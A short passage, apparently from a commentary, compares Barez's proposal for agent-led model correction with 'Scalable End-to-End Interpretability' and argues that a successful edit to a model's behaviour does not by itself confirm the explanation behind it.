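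The two positions overlap. Barez's agent still forms the hypotheses, chooses the tools and runs the tests, and *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* also calls for claims that people can check. The two sides differ mainly over who decides what to investigate and what counts as success.

Under Barez's proposal, a doctor can recognise a bad reason for refusing surgery, but can't easily judge whether a change to the weights will harm the model's advice about other patients, and so has to trust the agent's estimates. Barez also argues that a successful correction shows that the system found the right part of the model, but researchers can change a model's answer about the Eiffel Tower by editing layers that don't seem to store the fact. A successful correction therefore shows only that the edit changed the behaviour, and the explanation behind it still needs its own test.
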